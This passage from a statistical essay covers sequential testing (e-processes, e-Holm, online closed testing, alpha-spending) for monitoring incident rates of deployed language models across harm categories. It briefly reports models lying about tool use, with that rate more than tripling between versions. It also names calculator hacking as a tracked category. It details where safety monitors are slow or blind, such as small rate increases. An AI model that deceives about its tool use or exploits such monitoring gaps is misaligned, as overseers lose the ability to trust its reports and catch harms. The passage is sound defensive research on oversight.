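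The argument holds only if the next turn has at most a 5 in 100,000 chance of containing an incident, given everything in the record so far. Repeated requests from one user violate this condition because one incident makes the next very likely, and they invalidate the Poisson p-values for the same reason. Grading one turn from each of many randomly chosen conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, largely avoids the problem.

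### How long an alarm takes

At the harmful rate, 100,000 turns bring 10 incidents on average, so the logarithm of the evidence grows by

$$10 \ln 2 - 5 \approx 1.93 .$$

The alarm requires the log of the evidence to reach $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, which takes about 155,000 turns on average if the evidence lands exactly on 20, or about 168,000 allowing for overshoot. The 1.93 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates over 100,000 turns, a standard measure of how easy they are to tell apart. Ramdas and Wang prove that no e-process for testing one rate against the other grows faster in the long run.

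Being able to check the results at any time makes the test less sensitive at any particular time. By 100,000 turns, the continuous test catches a category at the harmful rate about 39% of the time, compared with 54% for the single test at 10 incidents. But the single test can be run only once, and to catch the category 95% of the time it would need about 330,000 graded turns, roughly twice the average that the continuous test needs. Ramdas and Wang report a similar saving for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A fixed test with 5% error rates needs 280 tosses, while a sequential test, which can also stop early and conclude that the coin is fair, needs 139 on average.

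A more serious weakness is that this test is designed to detect a doubling of the tolerated rate. The evidence grows on average only if the rate is above $5/\ln 2 \approx 7.2$ per 100,000. A category at 6 per 100,000 is above its tolerated rate but has only about a 19% chance of ever setting off an alarm. A test that compares 6 with 5 per 100,000 will catch it, but only after about 3.2 million turns on average, because such a small excess is hard to tell from chance when incidents are this rare.

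The monitor can use both tests, because the average of two e-processes is also an e-process. In betting terms, the sceptic puts 50 cents on each. The alarm sounds no later than when either bet has multiplied its stake by 40. Ignoring overshoot, this takes at most about 191,000 turns on average at a rate of 10 per 100,000, and 3.9 million at 6 per 100,000. Combining the tests slightly slows detection of large increases but makes it possible to detect small ones.

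### Betting on graded losses

Some incidents are worse than others, and a grader could score each turn from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible). Write $z_t$ for the score of turn $t$ and $\varepsilon$ for the highest average score the monitor tolerates. The sceptic's wealth after $t$ turns is

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \varepsilon)\bigr), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_i < 1/\varepsilon .$$

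*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to monitor the errors of deployed prediction systems. The number $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the bet. If the expected score of each turn, given the past, is at most $\varepsilon$, then each factor averages at most 1. The upper limit on $\lambda_i$ keeps the wealth positive even after a run of zeros. The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. When the scores are only 0 or 1, a constant bet of $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is almost exactly 1, reproduces the doubling test above.

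The sceptic must fix each bet before seeing the turn it applies to. A sceptic who saw $z_t$ first would bet 1 on turns with an incident and nothing on the rest. The wealth would double at every incident and never fall, so the fifth incident would set off an alarm even in a category at its tolerated rate, which produces five incidents per 100,000 turns on average.

A subtler version of the same mistake is to pick the alternative rate that best fits the data already collected. If there is one incident in the first 300 turns, the best-fitting rate is 1 in 300, and the likelihood ratio for that rate is about 25, so a single incident would be enough for an alarm. The doubling test, which fixes its alternative in advance, gives a value just under 2 for the same data.

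Bets may, however, depend on *earlier* turns, so the sceptic can learn. Timans and colleagues set each bet from the mean $\hat\mu_{t-1}$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ of the scores so far:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\ \min\left\{\frac{\hat\mu_{t-1}-\varepsilon}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}+(\hat\mu_{t-1}-\varepsilon)^2},\ \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\right\}\right\}.$$

This approximates the bet with the fastest growth, but the result is too small when incidents are rare. At 10 incidents per 100,000 turns, it settles near 0.5, while the best bet is 1. Betting 0.5 throughout would raise the average time to an alarm from about 155,000 to about 193,000 turns.

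Good bet sizes are hardest to learn at the start, when there is little data. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) adds a correction for this early uncertainty. The resulting tests detect false null hypotheses more often than earlier betting strategies on a range of real and synthetic problems, and their bets still approach the best size in the long run.

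### Stopping now and looking back

Suppose the evidence reaches 24 on a Friday evening, when nobody is watching, then drops to about 3 by Monday after 40,000 turns without an incident. Can the monitor still raise an alarm?

Hartog and Lei distinguish two guarantees. A method is *anytime-valid* if the monitor can stop at any moment, using only the data available by then, and rely on the evidence at that moment, which on Monday is 3. A method is *always-valid* if the monitor can also look back and pick the moment when the evidence was strongest. Ville's inequality limits the chance that the evidence *ever* reaches 20, so the test is also always-valid for an $\alpha$ fixed in advance. The monitor can therefore raise the alarm on Monday because of Friday's value.

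The monitor cannot keep treating 24 as an e-value, though, because the running maximum of an e-process is not an e-value, as Hartog and Lei point out. In the running example, at the tolerated rate, the maximum exceeds a large number $x$ with a probability of about $0.79/x$, so its expected value is infinite, whereas an e-value's must be at most 1. Multiplying Friday's 24 by evidence from a later study, or averaging it with the evidence for another category, would therefore lose the usual guarantee. The monitor can still report $1/24 \approx 0.042$ as a p-value that remains valid under continuous checking.

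### Monitors for single conversations

Recent work also applies sequential tests to language models, but mostly to single conversations or tasks. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. After each action, a second model, the verifier, scores the work so far. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

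The test statistic is again a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the scores so far are in failing and in successful runs. These probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from a few hundred past runs. An estimated ratio may not be an e-process, in which case the guarantee for Ville's threshold of $1/\alpha$ no longer holds. Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest ratio reached in each successful past run and set a threshold that only a small share of such runs would exceed. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, the method caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones, with a false-alarm limit of 40%. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. On a set of maths problems, early stopping kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens (the pieces of text a model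 produces).

A simpler rule may work about as well as E-valuator. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a rule that raises an alarm as soon as the safety score falls below a single threshold, set from labelled examples. They compared it with E-valuator on maths solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. The two caught similar shares of the bad cases, but the simple rule caught them earlier. The version of E-valuator that uses Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit in some of the maths tests, as expected when the ratios are estimated. The quality of the safety score mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful replies when the score came from a model trained to spot harm as a reply unfolds, but less than 80% when it came from a general safety classifier on the longer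 conversations.

These monitors can interrupt a harmful conversation while it is happening, which a test of the overall rate cannot do. But their error limit applies to each conversation separately. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe conversations produces about 5,000 false flags per 100,000 conversations, a thousand times the tolerated rate in the running example. Counting flags as incidents would therefore be almost useless for detecting a rise in the true rate from 5 to 10 per 100,000.

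## Closed testing across many categories watched at once

The doubling test covers a single category. Suppose the monitor ran it on all 20 categories and raised an alarm whenever the evidence for any category reached 20. Each category at its tolerated rate has about a 4.0% chance of ever reaching 20, so if all 20 categories were independent and at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 56%. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 20 × 20 = 400 and brings the FWER back to 5% or less. Ignoring overshoot, it also doubles the average wait for an alarm about a category at the harmful rate, from about 155,000 graded turns to about 310,000.

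The methods below are meant to shorten that wait, or to get more information from the same turns, when the list of categories is fixed. They were designed for clinical trials, genomics and online experiments, so applying them to harm categories goes beyond their original purpose.

### Holm's method on running data

Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling Type I and II Familywise Error*, adapted Holm's method to data that keep arriving. Their sequential Holm procedure limits the FWER to $\alpha$ and the chance of missing at least one harmful category to $\beta$. Both limits hold regardless of how the categories depend on one another.

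The procedure needs a running test statistic for each category, with two sets of thresholds. For $m$ categories and every whole number $r$ from 1 to $m$, there must be:

- an upper threshold that a category within tolerance has at most an $\alpha/r$ chance of ever reaching;
- a lower threshold that a category at or above the harmful rate has at most a $\beta/r$ chance of ever falling to.

Each requirement concerns only one category, so the monitor does not have to model how hate and harassment vary together. Ville's inequality gives the thresholds for the doubling test, which are $20r$ and $0.2/r$ when $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

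The monitor starts with $r = 20$ and grades turns until some category's evidence reaches 400 or falls to 0.01. At 400 it raises an alarm, and the alarm threshold for the remaining categories drops to 380, then 360, and so on. At 0.01 it clears the category, which means it accepts the null hypothesis and stops testing that category. The clearing threshold then rises to 0.2/19, then 0.2/18, and so on.

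Suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ categories are within tolerance. At most $m - m_0$ correct alarms can come before the first false alarm, so the threshold is still at least $20m_0$ at that point. Each of the $m_0$ categories has at most an $\alpha/m_0$ chance of ever reaching that level. These chances add up to at most $\alpha$, which bounds the chance of any false alarm. The same argument works for misses.

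The limit on misses has two drawbacks. It covers only categories with at least 10 incidents per 100,000 turns, so clearing a category with a rate of 8 does not count as a miss. Clearing a category also ends monitoring of it, which is risky for a model whose behaviour may change next month. An older procedure by Bartroff and Lai, restated in *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, avoids the second drawback by making clearance optional. It still limits false alarms but not misses.

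Bartroff and Song compared methods on 100,000 simulated sets of tests. In one setting, there were 20 independent streams of yes-or-no data, ten with a success rate of 40% and ten with 60%. Sequential Holm needed an average of 1,273 observations across all the streams. Holm's ordinary method, with a sample size chosen to give a similar chance of a miss, needed 3,040. A sequential Bonferroni procedure needed 1,337, so nearly all of the saving came from stopping early rather than from Holm's changing thresholds. With two to six correlated streams, sequential Holm saved between 0.8% and 16.5% compared with sequential Bonferroni.

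### Closed testing with e-values

Sequential Holm compares each category's evidence with a threshold and never adds up evidence from different categories. Closed testing can do so, because its local tests concern sets of categories. Hartog and Lei give every intersection hypothesis $H_J$ its own e-value $e_J$ and define the adjusted e-value of category $i$ as the smallest e-value among all the intersections that contain it:

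$$e_i^* = \min_{J \ni i} e_J .$$

The monitor raises an alarm for category $i$ if $e_i^* \ge 1/\alpha$, which is 20 in the running example. This is ordinary closed testing, because the smallest $e_J$ reaches 20 only if all of them do.

The proof of FWER control follows the one for p-values. If $T$ is again the set of categories within tolerance, the adjusted e-value of any category in $T$ is at most $e_T$. Therefore

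$$\Pr\Bigl(\max_{i \in T} e_i^* \ge 1/\alpha\Bigr) \le \Pr(e_T \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha .$$

If each $e_J$ is an e-process, closed testing is anytime-valid. It is also always-valid if $\alpha$ is fixed in advance. With $\alpha = 0.05$, there is at most a 5% chance that the adjusted e-value of any category within tolerance ever reaches 20.

### Averaging the evidence

To use the method, the monitor must combine the e-values for single categories into an e-value for each intersection. Averaging them works under any dependence, because the average of quantities with expected values of at most 1 also has an expected value of at most 1. Closed testing with plain averages is called e-Holm.

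Suppose four categories have e-values of 100, 59, 1 and 0.5. The obvious alternative to e-Holm is to use the reciprocal of each e-value as a p-value and apply Holm's method.

| Category | E-value | Adjusted e-value (smallest average) | e-Holm | E-value needed under Holm | Holm on inverse e-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 100 | 33.83 | Alarm | 80 | Alarm |
| Hate | 59 | 20.17 | Alarm | 60 | No alarm |
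| Harassment | 1 | 0.75 | No alarm | 40 | No alarm |
| Self-harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | No alarm | 20 | No alarm |

The hardest intersection to reject for hate combines it with harassment and self-harm. The average there is (59 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 20.17, just enough to reject. Holm's method divides only the largest e-value by three, which gives 19.67, slightly too low to reject. The average is higher because it includes the weak evidence from the two quiet categories. Hartog and Lei prove that averaging never raises fewer alarms than Holm's method applied to the inverses of the same e-values.

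The monitor does not have to compute all 15 averages. Only e-values below $1/\alpha$ can pull an average down past the threshold, so the hardest intersection for any category always combines it with all of those. e-Holm therefore raises an alarm for category $i$ exactly when

$$e_i \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} + \sum_{j:\, e_j < 1/\alpha}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - e_j\right).$$

In the example, the e-values for harassment and self-harm fall short of 20 by 19 and 19.5, so the threshold is 20 + 19 + 19.5 = 58.5. The other two e-values, 100 and 59, both exceed it. The list of categories must stay fixed because adding a fifth with an e-value of 1 would raise the threshold to 77.5 and undo the alarm about hate.

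With 20 categories, the gain from e-Holm depends on how many are bad. The evidence in a category at or below its tolerated rate tends towards zero, so with 19 quiet categories the threshold for the remaining one approaches 20 + 19 × 20 = 400, the same as Bonferroni's. With five bad categories and 15 quiet ones, the threshold for each bad category falls to about 320 once all five have passed 20, whereas Holm's method would require 400 for the first of them. At the harmful rate, the evidence grows from 320 to 400 in about 12,000 turns, so e-Holm saves little of a wait of about 300,000 turns.

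### What the simulations found

Hartog and Lei's simulations also show mostly small gains for e-Holm over a stronger version of Holm's method, which uses the inverse of each category's highest e-value so far. The first alarm from e-Holm never comes later than the first from that method, because the leading category's evidence is at its peak when the first alarm sounds.

They simulated 20 streams of normally distributed data, five of which had a real effect, and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of four effect sizes. At every effect size, e-Holm reached the first rejection strictly sooner in at least 5% of runs. In those runs it typically cut the time by about 10%, and by about 40% for the largest effect, where the tests were already very short.

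A second simulation used votes from the *New Yorker* caption contest, with 20 captions rated above a cutoff and 30 rated below it. An algorithm chose which caption to show next. e-Holm reached its first rejection sooner in 79% of runs, but needed only 1.2% fewer votes on average.

Hartog and Lei also tested a version with unequal weights, taken from graphs like those of Bretz and colleagues. On the caption data, it detected the first interaction between caption features about 10% sooner than the p-value version. But on simulated factorial experiments, it was faster on average only for the largest effect tested. Its FWER there was at most 0.2%, far below the 5% allowed, which suggests the method left much of its error allowance unused.

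They also caution that when only one test at a fixed sample size is needed, good p-values can be much more powerful than the best available e-values, and better averaging generally does not make up the difference. A developer that grades one batch of turns per release and never checks the results early should therefore use ordinary p-values.

### Graphs without the usual shortcut

Local tests that average e-values are not consonant, so the fast step-by-step algorithm for p-value graphs does not apply to them. With e-values of 25, 25 and 10, the average of all three is 20, and the local test rejects. But the average of 25 and 10 is 17.5, which is too low to reject, so closed testing cannot raise an alarm for any one category.

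Hartog and Lei developed replacement algorithms. When the categories have a fixed order of priority, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of categories. For any graph without loops, it grows at most in proportion to the number of categories times the number of arrows. For 20 categories, that product is at most 20 × 190 = 3,800, compared with about a million intersections.

This algorithm does not cover the earlier graph for self-harm and violent wrongdoing, because that graph contains a loop. With only four hypotheses, however, the monitor can compute all 15 weighted averages.

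### Choosing alpha after seeing the data

A developer might want a strict standard for withdrawing a model and a looser one for grading more turns, and might decide which to apply only after seeing the evidence. With p-values this breaks the error guarantee. E-values allow it in a specific sense. For any level $\hat\alpha$ that the monitor picks from the data, Hartog and Lei prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{at least one false alarm at level } \hat\alpha\}}{\hat\alpha}\right] \le 1 ,$$

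where the numerator is 1 if there is a false alarm and 0 otherwise. A false alarm at a strict level therefore uses up more of the allowance than one at a loose level.

Suppose the monitor always chooses either 0.01 or 0.05. If it raises a false alarm at level 0.01 0.5% of the time, that uses half the allowance, so it can raise one at level 0.05 at most 2.5% of the time. This is weaker than a guarantee that false alarms make up at most 1% of the occasions on which it chooses 0.01, but it still limits what a monitor can gain by choosing the level after seeing the data. Holm's method on p-values has no such limit. If the p-values are independent and the monitor picks the smallest level at which any alarm sounds, the expected value above can be infinite.

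In the four-category example, the monitor could report the alarm for lying about tools at level 1/33.83 (about 0.03) and the alarm for hate at about 0.0496.

A monitor that chooses $\alpha$ from the data must use the adjusted e-values at the moment it stops. It can use an earlier peak, such as last Friday's, only if $\alpha$ was fixed beforehand.

### Peaks from different days

Looking back can also miss categories whose e-values peak on different days. Suppose the monitor tracks only hate and harassment, and their e-values are 30 and 2 on Friday, then 2 and 30 on Monday. The average is 16 on both days, so e-Holm raises no alarm. Averaging the two peaks would give 30 and set off both alarms, but an average of peaks from different days may not be a valid test.

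Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, constructed a case in which averaging the peaks of e-processes fails to control the FWER. Two true null hypotheses have linked e-processes. For $\alpha = 0.05$, both start at 10 with probability 10%, and otherwise both are zero. At each step, with equal probability, the first doubles while the second halves, the second doubles while the first halves, or both halve. In a million simulated runs, averaging the peaks gave an FWER of about $1.08\alpha$, or 5.4%.

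The excess is small here, and Hartog and Lei prove that it stays modest if the e-processes are independent. With 30 true null hypotheses and $\alpha = 0.05$, they bound the FWER at 7%. But harm categories measured on the same turns are unlikely to be independent.

Tavyrikov and colleagues object to any method that cannot use separate peaks, because collecting more data can then make a researcher lose a discovery. Applying Holm's method to the inverse peaks avoids this problem. Each inverse peak is a valid p-value, and Holm's method allows any dependence between p-values. Because a peak never falls, more data cannot reverse an alarm.

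### Multiplying and pooling

Averaging e-values is slow to detect a problem spread thinly over many categories. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so it cannot reach 20 until at least one category's e-value does. If the e-values are independent, the monitor can multiply them instead. Two categories with e-values of 5 give an average of 5 but a product of 25.

Multiplying e-values may not give a valid e-value when the categories can depend on each other in any way. In the extreme case, two categories' incidents always occur in the same turns, both at the tolerated rate. After 100,000 turns, the product of their doubling tests has an expected value of $e^5 \approx 148$, but an e-value's expected value can be at most 1. The chance that the product ever reaches 20 is about 18%. Real categories overlap less, but if hate and harassment occur together more often than chance would predict,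 the product still grows on average when both are at their tolerated rates.

Pooling incident counts gives much of the speed of multiplication without that weakness. Let $K_J$ be the pooled count for $J$, in which a turn with incidents in several categories counts once. A doubling test that compares it with its limit of $5|J|$ per 100,000 turns is

$$G_{J,n} \approx 2^{K_J}\, e^{-|J|\,n/20{,}000}.$$

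If no turn has incidents in two categories, the pooled test is the product of the individual doubling tests. If some turns do, the product counts them more than once. The pooled test stays valid under any overlap, as long as the limit of $5|J|$ per 100,000 holds for each new turn given the whole record so far.

If the rates in all 20 categories double from 5 to 10 per 100,000, the pooled e-value against the intersection of all 20 null hypotheses reaches 20 after about 7,800 turns on average. This is evidence that the rate has risen in at least one category, but it doesn't identify which. An alarm for a particular category also requires an e-value of 20 in that category alone, which takes about 155,000 turns.

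Pooling again works badly when only one category gets worse. Suppose one category's rate doubles from 5 to 10 per 100,000 turns while the other 19 stay at 5. Over each 100,000 turns, the bad category adds 1.9 to the logarithm of the pooled evidence against all 20, and the others subtract about 29. The pooled evidence therefore shrinks towards zero, and closed testing never raises the alarm.

The monitor can give half the weight to the plain average and half to the pooled test. A single bad category then triggers an alarm by the time its e-value reaches 800, which takes about 346,000 turns on average instead of 310,000. If the rates in all 20 categories double, the general warning comes after about 9,600 turns. This seems a good compromise for detecting both a single failure and a general decline after an update.

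*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) proves the familywise bound for closed tests that use an e-process for each intersection and the usual threshold of $1/\alpha$. It also proves a version with a fixed end date and a separate threshold for each size of intersection, but that version requires a known joint distribution for the streams whose null hypotheses are true and a data collection schedule that does not depend on the results. Nobody knows the joint distribution of 20 harm categories, so the $1/\alpha$ version is the relevant one here.

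### Evidence that is valid only on its own stream

Averaging requires each e-process to remain valid when the monitor uses data from all the categories to decide when to stop. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that this requirement can fail. Their paper concerns the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, but the problem also affects familywise methods.

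A local filtration is the record of one stream, and the global filtration is the combined record of all streams. A local e-process is an e-value at any stopping time that depends only on its own stream, while a global e-process is one at any stopping time that depends on the combined record.

Their counterexample uses a fair coin. The first stream reports each toss as it happens, and the second reports the same tosses one step early. The e-process for the first stream bets on heads, so it grows by 50% after each head and shrinks by 50% after each tail. After the first toss, the monitor checks the second stream, which already shows the second toss. The monitor waits for one more toss if the second toss is heads and stops immediately if it is tails.

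| First toss | Second toss | Monitor stops after | E-process when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 2 tosses | 2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 toss | 1.5 |
| Tails | Heads | 2 tosses | 0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | 1 toss | 0.5 |

All four outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value is 1.25. The coin is fair and the bet would be valid on its own stream, but the monitor has used the second stream to take only the bets that win.

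The chance that a local e-process *ever* reaches 20 is still at most 5%, whatever else the monitor looks at, because it depends only on that process's own stream. Bonferroni's correction, sequential Holm and Holm's method on inverse peaks rely only on bounds of this kind, so they are unaffected. e-Holm is affected because its proof uses the expected value of an average at the moment the monitor stops. *Dynamic $e$-closure for online hypotheses with any-time-valid evidence* (2026) gives the same warning for averages over a fixed list of hypotheses.

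### Do harm categories on the same traffic qualify?

Let $\mathbf{Y}_n$ be the results for all streams in round $n$, and $X_n$ any background information about that round. Wang and colleagues show that local e-processes are also global if, given $X_n$, $\mathbf{Y}_n$ is independent of everything in earlier rounds. The results within a round may depend on each other in any way. Separately, they prove that local e-processes are global if the streams are independent.

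For a harm monitor, a round is one graded turn and $\mathbf{Y}_n$ is its 20 labels. The condition allows hate and harassment to overlap within a turn, and it allows a grader's errors to affect several labels of the same turn. It should hold if the monitor grades one turn from each of many randomly chosen conversations and the incident rates are constant.

Delayed labels could break it. Suppose an automatic grader labels hate at once, while human reviewers take a day to confirm incidents of self-harm. If the two tend to occur in the same turns, today's hate labels help predict the self-harm labels that arrive tomorrow, much like the second coin stream. The monitor can prevent this by adding a turn to the record only when all 20 of its labels are in, and by basing no decisions on labels that arrive early.

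After an alarm about mental health, the monitor might target its sampling and grade more conversations on that topic. Wang and colleagues' theorem allows this, because $X_n$ may depend on earlier results, but the e-value for each turn must then be valid for whatever kind of turn the monitor picks. A category with 3 incidents per 100,000 across all traffic could have 50 per 100,000 among conversations about mental health. Testing those conversations against a tolerated rate of 5 per 100,000 would raise a false alarm about the traffic as a whole.

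The assumption of constant rates is the hardest to defend. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category's rate varied more within a deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) may explain part of this. When rates move together from week to week, earlier labels carry information about the next turn, so the independence condition fails.

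But the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The bets remain fair or unfavourable if each category within tolerance has at most a 5 in 100,000 chance of an incident in the next turn, given the whole record for all 20 categories. This allows rates that vary between 2 and 4 in 100,000, but not rates that average 4 and reach 7 in some weeks, especially if the record for other categories can be used to tell when a bad week has begun.

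A monitor that cannot guarantee that the combined record is sound can repair its e-processes with an adjuster, a function that shrinks the running peak enough to make it a global e-process. One adjuster turns a peak of $M$ into $\sqrt{M} - 1$. Since running peaks never fall, this also solves the problem of evidence that peaks on different days. However, adjustment slows detection. To reach 400 after adjustment, a single bad category needs a peak of about 161,000, which takes about 620,000 turns on average. Tavyrikov and colleagues likewise found an appreciable loss of power in simulations with 200 hypotheses. Holm's method on the unadjusted peaks needs a peak of only 400, which takes about 310,000 turns, and it tolerates the same faults in the combined record. Holm's method is the better choice when those faults are likely and only one or two categories are expected to go wrong.

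## Adding new harm categories and new model versions

The methods above assume that the monitor knows every hypothesis from the start. In practice, each new kind of misbehaviour adds hypotheses. So does each release, because results for one model are weak evidence about the next. In Williams and colleagues' data, for example, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Fixes also add hypotheses, because the monitor must test whether a model changed in response to an alarm is within tolerance. The earlier count of 80 hypotheses, for 20 categories and four models, excludes fixes.

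Two obvious ways of handling this growth break the 5% bound. The first is to limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% separately for each release. Over four releases, the chance of at least one false alarm would then be about 19% if the releases are independent, and could reach 20% if they are not. A 5% bound per release may be good enough for some purposes, but it is weaker than a 5% bound over the life of the monitoring. The second way is to test the $i$-th hypothesis at level $0.05/i$. The sum of these levels reaches about 0.25 after 80 hypotheses and keeps growing without limit.

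Statisticians have studied growing lists of hypotheses mainly for genomics, website experiments and platform trials, which are clinical trials that can add new treatments during the trial. Fischer and colleagues also mention step-by-step changes to machine-learning algorithms as a case for online FWER control. Their theory does not address harm categories, so applying it to them is again an extension.

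### How a new category undoes an alarm

Every new category starts with an e-value of 1, and in the earlier e-Holm example, a fifth category with that e-value was enough to remove the alarm about hate. If the monitor adds calculator hacking as a category, the lowest average for hate drops from 20.17 to 15.4, below the threshold of 20, before anyone has graded any turns for the new category. The alarm about lying about tools would remain after two such additions, but not after three.

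Hartog and Lei present e-Holm for a fixed set of hypotheses, so this isn't a flaw in the method. But a monitor with a growing list of hypotheses must either retract an alarm on which the developer may already have acted or keep the alarm and give up the guarantee.

### The online closure principle

Fischer and colleagues asked what the local tests must be like for closed testing to give final answers as it goes along. They number the hypotheses in order of arrival and impose two conditions. The test of a set may use only the information available when the last member of the set arrives. The tests must also be predictable, which means that a rejection survives the addition of later hypotheses. In symbols, for any set $I$ drawn from the first $i$ hypotheses and any set $J$ of later ones,

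$$\phi_I = 1 \quad\text{implies}\quad \phi_{I \cup J} = 1 .$$

If the monitor rejects the claim that categories 1 and 3 are both within tolerance, it must also reject the claim that categories 1, 3 and 4 are all within tolerance. It does not have to reject the same claim about categories 1, 2 and 3, because category 2 was added before category 3.

With predictable tests, the decision about category $i$ depends only on sets drawn from the first $i$ categories. Any larger set adds later categories to one of these sets, and its test rejects whenever the smaller set's test does. The proof of FWER control doesn't change, since a false alarm still requires rejecting the set of all true null hypotheses.

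Using only current information does not guarantee that an alarm will stand when a new category is added. Fischer and colleagues show this with the pair of Bonferroni tests from the earlier example, where the p-values were 0.04 for lying about tools and 0.30 for calculator hacking. Both tests are valid and neither uses future information, but adding the second category cancels the first alarm.

Classical closed testing can test a category on its own at the full 5%. Because an online version must be predictable, it can do so only by giving up power to detect problems in later categories. Suppose self-harm comes first and its own test rejects whenever its p-value is at most 0.05. Every set made up of self-harm and later categories must then reject in the same cases, which uses up the whole 5% for that set. None is left for the later categories, so they can never set off an alarm unless self-harm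 does. To avoid this, the monitor has to test early categories more strictly than it would if the list ended with them.

Fischer and colleagues prove that any online procedure with FWER control is an online closed test. As in the classical case, they construct the test of a set so that it rejects if the procedure raises an alarm for any member. These tests are predictable because adding later members cannot remove an existing alarm.

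When the tests are consonant, the monitor can also use a shortcut and test each new category only once, together with all the earlier categories that have not set off an alarm. For the 80th hypothesis, this single test replaces tests of about $6 \times 10^{23}$ intersections.

### Why e-values come in anyway

*Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) connects this growing list with the continuous monitoring of a single category, where turns arrive one by one as categories do here. Let $T$ be the set of all categories within tolerance, including those nobody has thought of yet. As members of $T$ arrive, the monitor tests the ones it has so far. Because the tests are predictable, this running test never reverses a rejection, so the chance that it rejects at *any* point is at most $\alpha$. It is therefore an anytime-valid test of the claim that all of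 $T$ is within tolerance.

A test martingale can be constructed from any anytime-valid test. For a given distribution under which the null hypothesis is true, the martingale is the probability, given the data so far, that the test will ever reject, divided by that probability at the start. This ratio starts at 1 and, under that distribution, neither rises nor falls on average. When the test rejects, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is at most $\alpha$, so the ratio is at least $1/\alpha$. A monitor that raised an alarm when the ratios for all such distributions were at least $1/\alpha$ would therefore do at least as well as the original test.

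An online method that nobody can improve relies on test martingales, even if its inputs are ordinary p-values. Fischer and Ramdas prove this for a broader class of methods, which bound the number of false null hypotheses in any chosen set, and they build one, SeqE-Guard, from products of e-values. A familywise monitor may still use p-values, but an e-process for each set of categories is the natural starting point for a method that nobody can improve.

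### Alpha-spending

The simplest online method, alpha-spending, gives the $i$-th hypothesis a level of $\alpha\gamma_i$, where the shares $\gamma_i$ are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. It is a weighted Bonferroni correction for an endless list, and it is valid under any dependence for the same reason. Tian and Ramdas use the shares

$$\gamma_i = \frac{6}{\pi^2 i^2},$$

which add up to exactly 1 over an infinite list.

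With these shares, the first hypothesis gets a level of 0.030 and the 20th gets 0.000076. A single test of 100,000 turns needs 16 incidents to raise an alarm about the 20th category. At the harmful rate, it raises the alarm about 5% of the time, compared with 21% under the ordinary Bonferroni correction for 20 categories.

A continuous test raises its alarm when the evidence for the $i$-th category reaches

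$$\frac{1}{\alpha\gamma_i} \approx 32.9\, i^2 .$$

The 20th category needs an e-value of about 13,160 and the 80th about 210,600, compared with 400 under Bonferroni with 20 categories. The number of turns required rises much more slowly than the threshold, because evidence against a bad category grows exponentially. At the harmful rate, ignoring overshoot, the doubling test takes an average of about 310,000 turns to reach 400, 491,000 to reach 13,160 and 635,000 to reach 210,600. The threshold for the 80th category is therefore over 500 times the Bonferroni threshold, but reaching it takes only about twice as many turns.

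### Getting some of the allowance back

Alpha-spending uses up part of alpha on every hypothesis, including those that lead to correct alarms. A correct alarm cannot be a familywise error, so better methods reuse its share of alpha.

Online fallback, which Tian and Ramdas adapted from clinical trials, passes the level of a rejected hypothesis on to later ones:

$$\alpha_i = \alpha\gamma_i + \sum_{k<i} w_{k,i}\, R_k\, \alpha_k .$$

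Here $R_k$ is 1 if hypothesis $k$ has set off an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $w_{k,i}$ is the fraction of hypothesis $k$'s level that goes to hypothesis $i$. In the simplest version, the whole level goes to the next hypothesis. If the first category sets off an alarm, the level for the second rises from 0.0076 to 0.038. If the second doesn't set off an alarm, that level is lost. In simulations, Tian and Ramdas found almost no gain over alpha-spending when the real effects were scattered through the sequence, and a clear gain when they were bunched at the start.

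Fallback suits fixes well because the monitor can transfer the whole significance level for "lying about tools in GPT-5.4" to "lying about tools after the fix". If an alarm leads to a fix, the test of the fixed model is then at least as sensitive as the test that caught the problem. The monitor must choose these transfers before seeing the results, but the method allows any dependence between the categories.

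Fischer and colleagues derive a closely related method, closed alpha-spending, from their principle. It replaces $\gamma_i$ with $\gamma_{t(i)}$, where $t(i)$ is 1 plus the number of earlier hypotheses that have not set off an alarm. If five of the first 19 categories have set off alarms, the 20th takes the 15th place in the sequence and needs an e-value of about 7,400 instead of 13,160. The shares must not increase along the sequence, because otherwise the local tests may not be consonant, in which case the shortcut fails.

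ADDIS-spending, also by Tian and Ramdas, goes further and tries to charge only for hypotheses whose null looks true. ADDIS stands for "adaptive discarding". The method has two cut-offs, $\lambda < \tau$, and sets

$$\alpha_i = \alpha(\tau - \lambda)\,\gamma_{t(i)},$$

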